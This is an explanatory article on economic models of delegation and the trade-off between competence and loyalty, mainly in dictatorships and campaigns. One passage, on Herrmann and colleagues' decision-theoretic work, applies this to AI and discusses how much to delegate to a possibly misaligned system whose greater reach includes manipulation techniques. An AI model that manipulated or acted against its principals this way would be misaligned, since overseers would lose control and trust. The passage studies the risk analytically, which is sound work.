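# The trade-off between competence and loyalty in models of delegation, and what it implies for AI

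## What are competence and loyalty in a model of delegation?

The theory of delegation, a part of economics and political science, studies what happens when one party hands a task to another. The party handing over the task wants someone competent, meaning able to do it well, and loyal, meaning willing to do it faithfully. Several formal models imply that competence and loyalty can conflict, leading a rational ruler or employer to pick a mediocre helper over an excellent one. These models were developed to study firms, legislatures and dictatorships, and researchers have begun to ask similar questions about AI systems that make decisions for people.

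Economists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that takes it on the agent. The principal bears the consequences. Magazinnik's lecture slides for the course *Introduction to the American Political Process* give as examples a manager and an employee, a president and an executive agency, and Congress and the bureaucracy. In each pair, the principal cannot monitor the agent perfectly because doing so is impossible or too expensive.

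### A ruler and a minister

A ruler must set the grain tax for a distant province. If she sets it too high, the farmers starve, and if she sets it too low, her army goes short. The right figure depends on the harvest, which she has not seen. Her minister has toured the province and has a fair idea of how good the harvest was. His knowledge is hidden information, because she lacks it and cannot check his report without making the journey herself. He also acts out of her sight, and may bargain hard with the landowners or accept a gift and let them off. Economists call this hidden action, and the danger that the agent will misuse it moral hazard.

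The minister's competence is how well he can do the job, which includes how much he knows that the ruler does not. He is loyal if he acts for her even when he could betray her. Betrayal means a deliberate act against the ruler, his principal, such as a false harvest report, desertion to a rival or an attempt on the throne. An honest mistake is not betrayal, but the ruler may not be able to tell which has occurred. Low tax revenue, for example, might come from a bad harvest, an incompetent minister or a bribed one.

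Loyal conduct can come from incentives or from disposition. Suppose the landowners offer the minister 50 gold pieces to under-report the harvest. His post is worth 200 to him over the coming years, and he thinks there is an even chance that the ruler will find out and dismiss him. Betrayal would bring him 50 and cost him 100 on average, so he refuses. If the landowners raise the offer to 120, he accepts, though his character hasn't changed. A minister who is loyal by disposition, out of affection or conviction, turns down both offers. As long as the bribes stay small, the ruler cannot tell from the minister's conduct which sort she has.

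Incentives also depend on promises, and an autocrat's promises are hard to trust. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, point out that people in a dictatorship cannot rely on independent high courts, which make commitments credible in a democracy. They treat this problem, together with unequal information, as what connects work across the field. A minister who doubts he will receive his pension has less to lose by taking a bribe. A ruler doesn't need to make such promises to a minister who is loyal by disposition, but he cannot order anyone to be loyal in this way.

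### Delegating to a biased expert

In the standard model of delegation, the agent uses his authority as he thinks best, and what he thinks best differs somewhat from what the principal wants. The model leaves out bribes and coups. The textbook chapter *Delegation* calls the possible gap between the policy a legislature wanted and the policy its agency delivers "bureaucratic drift". The benefit of delegating comes from the agent's expertise, which lets him fit the policy to circumstances.

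A short derivation shows how competence and loyalty trade off. Suppose the tax is measured in cartloads of grain, and the ruler's loss is the square of the difference between the tax and the right figure, so large errors hurt her much more than small ones. Let σ² be the variance of the right figure under her beliefs, which measures her uncertainty. If she decides alone, her best choice is the average of the right figure under those beliefs, and her expected loss is σ².

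The minister removes a share c of that uncertainty, where c runs from 0 (he knows no more than she does) to 1 (he knows the harvest exactly). He also has a bias b: he would like the tax to be b cartloads above the right figure, perhaps because he keeps a cut. Given a free hand, he sets it at his best estimate plus b. The tax then misses by b plus whatever error is left in his estimate. That error averages zero, so the cross term drops out when one squares the sum, and the ruler's expected loss is b² + (1−c)σ². She does better to delegate when this is smaller than σ², which simplifies to

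cσ² > b².

The ruler delegates when the uncertainty that the minister removes is greater than the square of his bias. If σ is 10 cartloads and b is 6, then σ² is 100 and b² is 36, so she should delegate if the minister removes more than 36% of her uncertainty. If he removes 90%, her loss is 36 + 10 = 46, less than half of what it would be if she decided alone. If he removes only 30%, her loss is 36 + 70 = 106, and she should keep the decision.

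In this model, she is always better off with a more competent minister if his bias stays the same. Each extra tenth of her uncertainty that he removes saves her 10, whatever his bias. She may still reject a very able man, since a bias above 10 cartloads would outweigh even perfect knowledge.

Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, found that surprisingly few results in this literature depend on the principal's dislike of risk, which the squared loss builds in. Surprisingly many depend on an assumption that had drawn less attention, that uncertainty is the same whichever policy one picks. The derivation above also assumes that the ruler knows the minister's bias. If she thinks he is equally likely to want 6 cartloads too many or 6 too few, his bias averages zero but still adds 36 to her expected loss.

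*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) takes up that uncertainty for AI. The principal is unsure what an AI system believes and what it values, and she must judge whether it is aligned enough with her own aims to be worth delegating to. The answer depends on how much she delegates. To prefer the system's choice in every decision, she needs near-perfect alignment. For a particular kind of task, she may tolerate a good deal of misalignment if the system is accurate enough. The grain tax example shows why delegating every decision requires so much alignment. In a province where the ruler's uncertainty is only 25, a minister with a bias of 6 gives her a loss of 36 even if he knows everything, and a ruler who delegates all her provinces will include that one.

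Herrmann and colleagues add a quantity missing from the inequality, reach, which is the acts open to the agent. A more capable agent may have options that its principal never had (they mention sophisticated manipulation techniques), so it may also face different decisions than she would have. Greater reach can make a misaligned agent worth having, but it can also make delegation unwise even when the principal trusts the agent's judgement.

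### The ally principle

If all the candidates know the same amount, they differ only in b², and the ruler should choose the one with the smallest bias. Political scientists call this the ally principle, meaning that the principal picks the agent whose aims are closest to her own. *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo 2010) summarises findings by Bendor and Meirowitz and others that the principle holds when the agents are fully informed and differ only in their aims, but can fail when their capacities differ or when they are not fully informed.

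Differences in capacity are easy to put into the example, again with σ² at 100.

| Who sets the tax | Bias b | Share of uncertainty removed c | Ruler's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler herself | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Close ally, half informed | 2 | 0.5 | 54 |
| Distant expert | 6 | 0.9 | 46 |
| Distant amateur | 6 | 0.3 | 106 |
| Close ally, as well informed as the expert | 2 | 0.9 | 14 |

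The distant expert produces a loss of 46 and the half-informed ally a loss of 54, so a ruler who followed the ally principle here would choose the wrong candidate. The principle still holds under incomplete information if losses are squared and all candidates are equally ignorant, because their ignorance adds the same amount to the loss from each. With other loss functions and asymmetric shocks, a candidate who leans one way may produce a smaller loss than a slightly nearer one who leans the other way.

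Jo's own contribution is a case in which the ally principle fails even though every official is fully informed. Agencies have a head and permanent staff, the staff move first, and the head must spend effort to overrule them. Suppose the ruler wants an outcome of 0, the staff want 10, and the head overrules them only if the outcome would be more than 4 away from his own ideal. A head who shares the ruler's ideal lets the staff move the outcome to 4, while a head whose ideal is −4 stops them at 0. The ruler therefore does better with a head who disagrees with her in the opposite direction from the staff. Jo also reports that tests of the ally principle are indirect and their results mixed, partly because nobody has a proper measure of agencies' preferences.

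The rule that competence does no harm also has an exception. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, study a principal who gives the agent a set of permitted decisions to choose from, and they find that for intermediate levels of bias she prefers to appoint an amateur. A smaller example than theirs shows why. Suppose the right tax is 0, 2 or 10 cartloads with equal probability, and the minister wants 5 more than the right figure. An amateur can recognise a good year, when the right figure is 10, but cannot tell 0 from 2, so in a poor year he aims at 6. The ruler permits only 1 and 11. In a poor year he is indifferent between them and, we assume, takes 1. In a good year he takes 11, so she is never more than one cartload off. An expert with the same bias can tell 0 from 2, so when the right figure is 2 he aims at 7 and takes 11. To prevent this, she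 has to permit 2 and 12 instead, which raises her average squared loss from 1 to about 2.7.

### Three claims about ability and loyalty

People who say that rulers trade competence for loyalty may mean different things. The weakest claim is that both qualities are desirable. This follows from the inequality, because a larger c lowers the ruler's loss and a larger b raises it, and she would most prefer the candidate in the last row of the table.

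A stronger claim is that no candidate is both able and loyal. If so, the last row is empty, and the ruler has to choose between the half-informed ally and the distant expert. She can try to improve the supply of candidates by searching more widely or by training the ally. Training doesn't make the ally less loyal, and if it lets him remove 60% of her uncertainty instead of 50%, his cost falls to 44 and he becomes a better choice than the expert.

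The strongest claim is that competence itself causes disloyalty. An able minister may have better offers elsewhere, judge better which plots will succeed, or tell lies that are harder to catch. A crude way to model all of these is to let the bias grow with knowledge, say b = 12c. The ruler's loss becomes 144c² + (1−c)·100, which is lowest, at about 83, when the minister removes roughly 35% of her uncertainty. A minister who removes 70% leaves her slightly worse off than having none, and one who knows everything leaves her with a loss of 144. She would now refuse to train him past 35% even if the training were free.

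Only the last of these three claims, that ability breeds betrayal, makes more competence dangerous in itself. The makeup of a ruler's court can't establish this claim, because we would also expect a court full of mediocre loyalists if few people are both able and loyal. The two explanations differ on whether the ruler would want her current loyal ministers to become more able.

### Where the idea came from

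The worry about competence and loyalty is much older than the models. Han Fei, a Chinese philosopher of the third century BC, warned that a ruler who appoints worthy men gives them the means to overpower him, while a ruler who promotes people at random sees the business of the state fail. He advised rulers to keep personal control of rewards and punishments, the "two handles" of government. Machiavelli, in *The Prince*, written around 1513, judged a prince by whether the men around him were both able and faithful. He expected incentives to supply a good part of the loyalty, and advised the prince to keep a minister faithful with honours and riches.

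Economists came to the subject by studying firms. *Favoritism in Organizations* (Prendergast and Topel, 1996) starts from the fact that firms seldom have objective measures of performance and so rely on supervisors' opinions. In the model, a supervisor wants subordinates he likes to be paid more and those he dislikes to be paid less. He distorts his report more when his feelings are stronger or the worker's pay depends more on the report, and less when the firm penalises bias more heavily. Distorted reports lead the firm to put people in the wrong jobs. The firm may respond by giving extra weight to things a supervisor cannot distort, such as seniority, or it may put up with some favouritism because supervisors value the power. Supervisors in this model are not threatened by able subordinates. Liking is assumed to be unrelated to talent, so the favourites and the best workers are often different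 people.

In *Allies as rivals*, Glazer (2002) shows how the ability of staff can threaten their employer. Able staff help the head of an organisation win rents from outside, which are gains that go to whoever competes for them best. But they can also seek rents inside the organisation, and the most able staff are the best at it. Glazer finds that an employer hires more able staff when outside competition is stiffer and when the firm has fewer assets, which makes sense if a rich firm gives its employees more to fight over. He also finds that both high-ability and low-ability employers may prefer low-ability staff.

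Egorov and Sonin's *Dictators and their Viziers* (2011) shifts the setting from the firm to the dictatorship, where an able subordinate can help to overthrow the ruler. In a 2013 Moscow Times article, *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, one of the two compared their work to the toy models of the atom in school physics, which give a rough idea of how things work but are often useless for precise forecasts.

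## Why would a ruler choose a less able adviser?

In Egorov and Sonin's 2011 model, an able adviser is more likely to betray his ruler because he can tell when she is about to fall, and so when betrayal is safe. Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, calls it the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. A ruler needs good information to survive, so Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, find it surprising that dictators end up, almost as a rule, with loyal but incompetent subordinates. They also cite the political scientist Milan Svolik's estimate that coups removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002, so a dictator has good reason to fear betrayal.

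### What it costs to bribe a vizier

The model has three characters: a dictator who wants to stay in power, an enemy who wants to replace her, and a vizier (the old title for a chief minister) who advises her. With probability q, the enemy is strong enough to topple her if she does nothing. If she protects herself, for example by calling out the guard, she survives however strong the enemy is. Protection is expensive, so she wants to use it only in years when she needs it, but she cannot tell which years those are without help.

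How well the vizier can tell whether there is danger depends on his competence, θ, which runs from 0 to 1. When the danger is real, he always sees signs of it. When there is no danger, he recognises this with probability θ and otherwise sees the same signs. A vizier with θ = 0 sees signs of danger every year, which makes his warnings worthless, while one with θ = 1 sees them only when the danger is real.

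After the vizier sees signs of danger, the enemy offers him a bribe to tell the dictator that all is well. If he refuses and warns her, she protects herself, survives and pays him his wage w. If he accepts, she does nothing. If the enemy is then strong, she falls and the vizier collects the bribe. If the enemy is weak, she survives and discovers the lie, and neither side pays him.

So he has to ask how likely it is that the danger is real. Signs of danger appear in all the dangerous years, which are a share q of the total, and in a share 1−θ of the safe ones. By Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, the chance that the danger is real once he has seen the signs is

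p = q / (q + (1−q)(1−θ)).

Treason is worth p times the bribe, and loyalty is worth w for certain. The largest bribe he refuses is therefore w/p, which works out as

L = w + (1−θ)·((1−q)/q)·w.

The first term compensates the adviser for the wage he loses by lying. The second compensates him for the risk that the dictator survives despite the lie. That risk shrinks as the adviser gets better at judging the danger, and the second term is zero when θ = 1. The adviser then knows that the dictator will fall if the adviser says nothing, so the enemy only has to offer more than his wage.

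Suppose the wage is 1, the danger is real half the time, and the enemy's bribe is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 4. The formulas give the first three results below, and the last two follow from those three.

| Competence θ | Chance that the danger is real, once he sees signs | Largest bribe he refuses | Chance that he stays loyal when he sees signs | Chance that the dictator falls | Chance that she pays for protection |
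|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 1.5 | 37.5% | 31% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 25% | 37.5% | 12.5% |

The fool sees danger every year and betrays the dictator in half of all years, while the expert betrays her in 37.5% of them. But half of the fool's betrayals happen when the enemy is weak and do her no harm, whereas the expert betrays her only when it will bring her down. The expert is therefore the greater risk. The only benefit of competence in the model is that she pays for protection in one year out of eight instead of one out of two.

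The expert and the fool have the same wage, receive the same offers and care equally about money. If the fool had the expert's information, he would betray the dictator for the same bribe as the expert. Training a dull and faithful vizier would therefore make him less faithful, so competence itself causes disloyalty in this model. This applies only to loyalty that comes from incentives, because nobody in the model is loyal by disposition.

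### How much competence to hire

The dictator chooses a vizier and sets his wage, w. Let Y be what staying in power is worth to her, C the cost of protection, and A the largest bribe the enemy might offer, with every amount up to A equally likely. Let s = q + (1−q)(1−θ) be the probability that the vizier sees signs of danger. A less competent vizier has a higher s because he more often sees danger where there is none. The largest bribe he refuses is ws/q, so he stays loyal with probability ws/(qA).

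If the dictator had no vizier and never protected herself, she would keep her throne with probability 1−q. A vizier adds to this

(ws/(qA))·(qY − s(C + w)) − (1−s)w.

The first bracket is the chance that the vizier is loyal. The second is the net value to the ruler of a loyal vizier's warnings. They save a throne worth Y when the danger is real, but she pays for protection and for his wage every time he warns her. The last term is his wage in the years when he sees no danger.

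Once she has picked the best wage for each level of s, the vizier is worth more to her the smaller the sum

qA/s + Cs.

The first part of this sum falls as s rises, since a vizier who sees danger everywhere is expensive to bribe. The second part rises with s, since she pays for protection whenever a loyal vizier warns her. The sum is smallest when s = √(Aq/C), and translating that back into competence gives the formula in the 2011 paper:

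θ* = 1 − (√(Aq/C) − q)/(1−q).

In this example, the throne is worth 10, protection costs 5, and the danger is again real half the time. We calculated the wages and the loyalty in this table ourselves, using the same model.

| Largest bribe A | Best competence θ* | Best wage | Chance that he stays loyal when he sees signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 34% |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 17% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 9% |

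As the enemy gets richer, the dictator hires a less able vizier and pays him less, and he is less likely to stay loyal. In the last row, her vizier is mediocre and will probably betray her. A more able one would need a higher wage to be equally loyal, and she has largely given up trying to outbid the enemy. Mediocre viziers are more loyal only when compared with abler men on the same pay facing the same enemy, a condition often left out when people summarise the 2011 paper as saying that weak dictators hire mediocre but loyal men.

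A higher cost of protection, C, makes competence more valuable because the ruler loses more on each false alarm. With A at 4, raising C from 5 to 6 raises the best θ from 0.74 to 0.85. Sonin made a related point about Russia in The Moscow Times, writing that ministers cannot be as incompetent as parliamentary deputies because they have more responsibility. The chance of danger, q, matters less in this example. Raising it from 0.45 to 0.5 slightly raises the best θ if A is 4 and slightly lowers it if A is 5.

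The formula for θ* does not include Y, the value of the throne, so a dictator with more to lose does not choose a less able vizier, though she does pay him more.

Egorov and Sonin assume that A exceeds Y, meaning that the enemy may offer the vizier more than the throne is worth to the dictator. By our own calculation, the formula is flawed because the dictator would never choose θ* under that assumption. The vizier cannot see danger more than 100% of the time, so s cannot exceed 1, which requires q ≤ C/A. The wage that goes with θ* is positive only if q > 4AC/(A+Y)². Both conditions can hold only if 4A² is less than (A+Y)², which means that A must be less than Y. If A exceeds Y, the dictator would do best to have no vizier.

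The example above therefore drops the assumption and keeps A well below 10. The flaw does not affect the central result that able viziers are cheaper to bribe, because the largest bribe a vizier refuses depends only on his wage, his competence and the chance of danger. It does narrow the claim about which rulers hire fools, which holds in this version of the model when the enemy is fairly rich. An enemy who could offer more than the throne is worth would leave the dictator with no adviser.

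### Who applies for the job

In the model so far, the dictator can hire any vizier she likes. In practice, able people can choose other careers, and whether they want the post depends partly on what happens to traitors.

Suppose that a vizier who lies to a dictator and then sees her survive also suffers a punishment π. The largest bribe he refuses becomes

w + (1−θ)·((1−q)/q)·(w + π).

Harsher punishment makes every vizier more loyal except one with θ = 1, who never backs the losing side and so has no punishment to fear. Suppose the wage is still 1, the chance of danger one half and the largest bribe 4. If a disloyal vizier loses only his wage, an able candidate with θ = 0.8 stays loyal 30% of the time when he sees danger, and a dull one with θ = 0.2 stays loyal 45% of the time. Adding a punishment of 9, which might stand for execution, raises these figures to 75% and 100%.

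Executing traitors can leave a dictator with a poor vizier even if she wants a good one. Part of the post's appeal is the chance of a large bribe, and the threat of execution makes that chance worth much less. By our calculation, the post is worth 1.49 to the able man under the mild rule and 1.06 under the harsh one. For the dull man, its value falls from 1.30 to 1.00. If the able man could earn 1.2 as a merchant and the dull man 0.9, both would apply under the mild rule, but only the dull man would apply under the harsh one.

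She might prefer to promise mercy, or at least a punishment short of death, but such a promise is hard to keep. After a failed plot, the traitor has shown that he will betray her for money, and she gains nothing that year by sparing him. Candidates can foresee this. Egorov and Sonin argue in the 2011 paper that this inability to commit to a milder punishment is one reason why democracies tend to have more talented people in government. In a democracy, a minister who plots against a prime minister and fails will lose his job but can expect to live.

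Our example relies on able candidates having better alternatives. If they don't, the argument weakens, because even under the harsh rule the post is worth slightly more to an able candidate than to a less able one. The example also assumes that the dictator punishes only the guilty. If she sometimes executes honest viziers after a false accusation, even someone who would never take a bribe has a reason to stay away, and candidates with safe careers elsewhere have the most to lose by taking the post.

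### What a ruler loses with the throne

Sonin wrote in The Moscow Times that a leader favours loyalty over competence more strongly when he worries about what will happen to him after he steps down. A ruler who expects a trial loses more by leaving office than a king whose son will inherit or a president who can retire to his country house. Sonin's example was Hitler, who in the last months of the war replaced professional commanders with men who had helped him found the Nazi party.

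We can treat Y as the gap between keeping power and losing it, so that a secure succession makes Y smaller. If the dictator is free to raise the wage, succession has no effect on competence, because Y does not appear in the formula for θ*. If the wage is fixed, our own calculation gives the best s as q(A+Y)/(2(C+w)), which rises with Y. A dictator who has more to lose and cannot raise the wage therefore wants a less competent vizier, who sees danger more often and is harder to buy.

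In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) hold the wage fixed and use the effect of higher stakes to explain why some dictatorships get worse with age. They call the end state, which is both repressive and incompetent, a "degenerate autocracy".

The 2026 version of *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* also changes what the adviser, now a "lieutenant", can get wrong. In an earlier draft (Egorov and Sonin, 2023), the adviser's signal never misses a real danger, so a loyal but incompetent adviser wastes the dictator's money on protection but never lets her walk into a disaster. In the 2026 version, the lieutenant can both raise false alarms and miss real dangers. His signal is right with probability θ, which ranges from one half (no better than a coin toss) to 1, so he may honestly tell the dictator that she is safe when she isn't.

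The price of treason follows from the same reasoning as before. A lieutenant who has seen signs of danger stays loyal if his reward from the opposition is no more than

w + ((1−q)(1−θ)/(qθ))·(w + π).

This threshold falls as θ rises, and for a lieutenant who is certain of the danger it is again just his wage. The reward now represents his affinity with the opposition, which he knows and the dictator doesn't. It might be money or an expected place in the next government. Egorov and Sonin assume it is independent of his competence, so able lieutenants are no more inclined to favor the opposition than others. They note that a positive correlation between the two would strengthen the result.

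The dictator weighs the risk of losing power against what she gives up by playing safe. She loses power when she takes the risky course while vulnerable, either because the lieutenant lied or because he was mistaken. She plays safe every time he warns her. She picks a less competent lieutenant when losing power would be worse for her, and a more competent one when playing safe means giving up a lot.

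She could also appoint two lieutenants. Egorov and Sonin argue that this lets her hire abler people, because a traitor can no longer be sure that his colleague will lie too. This works only if she plays safe when either lieutenant warns her. In their text, she plays safe only when both do, which would let a single liar bring her down. If one warning is enough, their argument holds because a traitor succeeds only if his colleague has missed the danger or is also lying, so he wants a larger reward for betraying her. This rule also causes more false alarms. Higher stakes still lead her to choose less able people, as with a single lieutenant.

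### How repression makes advice worse

In the 2026 model, the winner of every struggle for power decides whether to repress the loser, which means executing him. A loser who survives will challenge again. If the winner executes him, there may be no challenger in the next period, and any who appears will be new.

Executing a defeated rival also gives the ruler a reputation that she cannot lose. If she is overthrown later, the new ruler will infer from her record that she would execute him if she returned to power, which gives him good reason to execute her first. Egorov and Sonin show that a ruler with a record of repression always executes a defeated rival who has none, since her own reputation cannot get any worse. A ruler with no such record executes a defeated rival who has one, as long as the rival is unlikely to die soon of natural causes.

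When neither side has executed anyone before, the outcome depends on what they expect. There is always an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing alone) in which every winner executes every loser, because a ruler who expects to die upon losing power whatever she does gains nothing by sparing the loser. Under some conditions there is also an equilibrium in which nobody starts executing losers. Those conditions are broader when execution is a worse fate, because a bad reputation then does more harm, and when repression does little to prevent new challenges.

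If the ruler does start executing defeated rivals, she faces fewer challenges, but losing one now means death. With more at stake, she replaces able lieutenants with less able ones, who are more loyal because they are less sure when the opposition will win, and policy suffers. Egorov and Sonin prove that advisers are at least as competent in the peaceful equilibrium as in any mixed one, where repression comes and goes, and at least as competent in any mixed one as in the equilibrium where every winner executes the loser. They also find that, outside the peaceful equilibrium, more effective repression leads to less competent advisers, because facing fewer challenges makes power more valuable and gives the ruler more to lose.

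In the model, rulers who expect to survive a defeat can risk having capable advisers. This peaceful equilibrium has historical parallels. Of Mexico's 54 leaders in the nineteenth century, 17 held the office more than once, and General Santa Anna came back at least five times. Deng Xiaoping fell from favour in China and later returned to lead the country.

The theory implies that a dictator may begin with brilliant subordinates and end with poor ones, even if his own judgement does not decline. Egorov and Sonin write that Vladimir Putin has relied more and more on old personal connections over a quarter of a century, and has given high posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards. They acknowledge that Francisco Franco did the opposite, bringing in economic reformers in 1957–59, nearly two decades after he took power in Spain. This followed a steep fall in repression, so it fits the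 theory, but it also means that a long reign alone does not predict bad advisers.

### Where the disastrous decisions come from

Egorov and Sonin write that a ruler with a bad reputation chooses worse subordinates and so raises the probability of a fatal policy mistake, but by our reckoning their equations do not quite support this. In the model, a fatal mistake means taking the risky course while vulnerable, which is exactly how the ruler loses power. She chooses her lieutenant to keep the chance of that low, given what she must give up for safety. When losing power becomes worse for her, she will give up more to avoid it, so her chance of making the fatal mistake in a given struggle cannot go up.

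In the following example, a dictator with more at stake chooses a less able lieutenant, which makes her slightly safer but leads her to play safe more often when she has no need to. Suppose she is vulnerable half the time, the lieutenant's wage is 1, his punishment for failed treason is 4, and the safe policy reduces her payoff by 5. The opposition's possible rewards to him follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1.5, so small rewards are the most common. If the gap between winning and losing is worth 11 to her, she picks a lieutenant whose signal is right about 90% of the time, and she has about a 21% chance of losing a struggle. If the gap is worth 15, she picks one who is right about 86% of the time, and her chance of losing falls to about 20%.

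Choosing a less able lieutenant hurts the dictator in decisions where he has no reason to lie. If she asks him about a harvest plan or a foreign war, and the opposition has nothing to gain from the answer, only his competence matters. He will now be wrong 14% of the time instead of 10%. Egorov and Sonin mention such decisions, and say that disasters such as Nicholas II's entry into the First World War and the invasion of Ukraine happened because advisers failed to warn their rulers, not because of treason. On this reading, the dictator gets honest but bad advice about the war because she chose her advisers to protect herself from a coup.

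This explanation assumes that the ruler consults the same people about policy and treason, an assumption that is not in the equations. If she could consult an able economist who knew nothing about plots and have a less able security chief watch for them, her fear of treason would not harm her economic policy. The assumption is more plausible for war than for harvests, because a general who can judge whether an invasion will succeed can probably also judge whether a coup would.

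The list of disasters is not strong evidence for the theory either, because Egorov and Sonin picked the cases for how badly they turned out. They say that people could have argued for each of these decisions in advance. Argentina's junta, for example, had some reason to think that Britain would respond weakly to its seizure of the Falklands. A ruler with excellent advisers will sometimes lose a reasonable gamble, and outsiders may find it hard to distinguish that loss from a blunder by a ruler with bad advisers.

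In both models the adviser can betray the ruler only by helping someone else replace her. Gehlbach points out that the 2011 model assumes the ruler has a vizier and that the threat comes from an outsider, whereas many rulers have had to fear that their own adviser would take the throne.

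## Why do able subordinates have less reason to save their ruler?

An able minister can fail his ruler just by making too little effort to save her, without taking a bribe or joining a plot. His effort depends on what he would lose if she fell, which is not much if the next government would also want to employ him. Economists call what he could expect elsewhere his outside option.

*The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) models a dictatorship over many periods. In each period, the dictator hires a subordinate who is either competent or incompetent at a task such as economic policy. The subordinate then chooses how loyal to be, which determines the dictator's chance of survival. An unemployed subordinate may get a post after the current dictator falls. Competence here means skill at the economic task, so a competent subordinate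 need not know more about plots than anyone else, unlike the able vizier in the bribery model.

Zakharov finds that less competent subordinates are more loyal. *The Price of Loyalty*, from Fisher College of Business, suggests this is because competent people are useful to any leader, while incompetent people are easy to replace and keep their posts only if the present leader survives.

### Two ministers on the same wage

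In a simplified example of our own, a ruler faces a single revolt and has a 40% chance of surviving it if her minister does nothing. He can improve her chances by working through the night and calling in favours, but each further improvement is harder than the last. Raising her chance by x takes 100x² units of effort, so 10 percentage points take 1 unit and 40 points take 16.

If the ruler survives, she pays her minister a wage of 100. If she falls, the chance that the new ruler hires him at the same wage is 80% if he is able and 20% if he is dull. If the ruler's survival is worth D to the minister, his gain from effort x is Dx − 100x², which is largest when x = D/200.

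| | Able minister | Dull minister |
|---|---|---|
| Wage if the ruler survives | 100 | 100 |
| Expected wage if she falls | 80 | 20 |
| What her survival is worth to him | 20 | 80 |
| Cost of the effort he chooses | 1 | 16 |
| Ruler's chance of survival | 50% | 80% |

The able minister would rather the ruler survived and spends a little to help her, but the dull minister spends 16 times as much.

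The ruler could pay the able man more. If his expected wage elsewhere stayed at 80, he would work as hard for 160 as the dull man does for 100. But if the next ruler would match whatever she pays, she would have to offer 400, because each raise also improves his prospects after her fall. Threats have a similar weakness. Egorov and Sonin point out that a dictator can punish people only if she survives, so a minister who expects her to fall has little to fear from her.

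To see which minister she would choose, suppose a revolt like this happens every year. She can expect to last five years with the dull man but only two with the able man. Leave wages aside, and suppose a year in power is worth 10 to her with the dull man and more with the able man, who runs the economy better. The able man has to add about 9.6 a year to be worth hiring if she values next year's payoff at 90% of this year's, but just 2.5 if she values it at half.

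This agrees with Zakharov's results. Dictators hire incompetent subordinates more often when they care more about the future and when they benefit less from competence. A patient ruler has more to gain from surviving, even though she may also have more reason to invest in good government. Dictators who value economic performance hire abler people and fall sooner, so Zakharov predicts that longer tenures will not go with better economic performance, and he says this is what we observe. This is weak support for the model, since many other theories also predict unimpressive economies under long-serving dictators.

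The able minister's advantage also depends on what later rulers want. If they all preferred dull men, his chance of a post after the revolt might fall to 20% too, and he would work as hard as the dull man to save the present ruler. The trade-off therefore lasts only if able people have careers outside government or some future rulers want competent ministers.

### Why campaign teams lose their best people

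The same problem arises in democracies. *La Cordata* (Dessein and Garicano, 2025) models elections between two teams, each with a leader and a follower. A leader can hire an able follower, who has good options elsewhere, or a loyalist, who has none. Partway through the campaign, news such as a poll or a scandal favours one team, and each follower decides whether to stay. A team loses if its follower leaves after bad news. A follower who stays gets a government job if the team wins and nothing if it loses.

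The able follower stays only if his chance of winning times the value of the job is at least the value of his outside option. Suppose the job is worth 100 to him and leaving is worth 30. He adds 2 more points to the campaign than a loyalist would. The news is equally likely to give either team 7 points, and luck on election day then moves the result by up to 10 points either way, with every amount equally likely. If the rival team has a loyalist, the leader's chances of winning are as follows.

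| Her follower | Chance of winning after good news | Chance of winning after bad news | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalist | 85% | 15% | 50% |
| Able, free to leave | 95% | 0% | 47.5% |
| Able, bound to stay | 95% | 25% | 60% |

After bad news, staying is worth only 25 to the able follower, so he takes the 30 and leaves. The leader would hire him if he could commit to staying. Since he can't, she does better with the loyalist, and so does her rival. Each leader still wins half the time, as she would if both had able followers, so neither gains from the switch. The public loses because whichever team wins will fill government posts with less able people.

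More accurate polls make loyalty more valuable. If the news were worth only 4 points, the able follower would still have a 40% chance after bad news and would stay, giving the leader a 60% chance overall. When the news is worth 7 points, he learns from bad news that his team will probably lose while he can still go elsewhere. Dessein and Garicano find that leaders also lean towards loyalists when able people have better alternatives or add less to the campaign, and when luck on the day matters less.

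A leader may still hire an able follower who she knows will leave after bad news. If the news is worth 5 points, he stays when the rival team has a loyalist but leaves when it has someone as able as himself. Both leaders hire able followers anyway, because a leader who switched to a loyalist would lower her own chance from 50% to 40%. The switch would also improve the chance of her rival's able follower, so he would stay after bad news.

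Close elections favour loyalists too. If news is again worth 7 points but one team has a head start of 8, the favourite can safely hire an able follower, who will stay even after bad news. The underdog has no hope after bad news whoever she hires, so a loyalist's willingness to stay doesn't help her. Hiring an able follower and gambling on good news raises her overall chance of winning from 17.5% to 22.5%. Adding more rival teams favours loyalists, because each team is then less likely to win and able followers are readier to leave. When half the teams get good news, Dessein and Garicano can show this only if able followers are not too much better than loyalists.

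The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that the best workers should do the late tasks that nobody can repeat, because mistakes there do the most damage. Dessein and Garicano find that in a campaign with several jobs to fill, a leader may do the reverse if able people might leave. The leader then gives the final, critical task to a loyalist, and the able follower does earlier work that the team can redo.

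The real cases show that people left, but not always why. Bruno Le Maire advised François Fillon on foreign affairs in the 2017 French presidential campaign. He resigned when Fillon, who was under investigation, confirmed that he would stay in the race. Emmanuel Macron won and made Le Maire finance minister. The model predicts that an able follower would act this way, but someone who objected to serving a candidate under investigation would also have resigned.

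### Why higher pay does not solve the problem

In politics, the main reward is a post after victory, and a campaign cannot easily make that post more valuable. Start-ups have more freedom, since they can offer shares that pay out if the firm succeeds. Dessein and Garicano therefore let the leader choose a bonus for winning, but she can't ask the follower for a deposit that he would lose by leaving, or make the bonus depend on the news.

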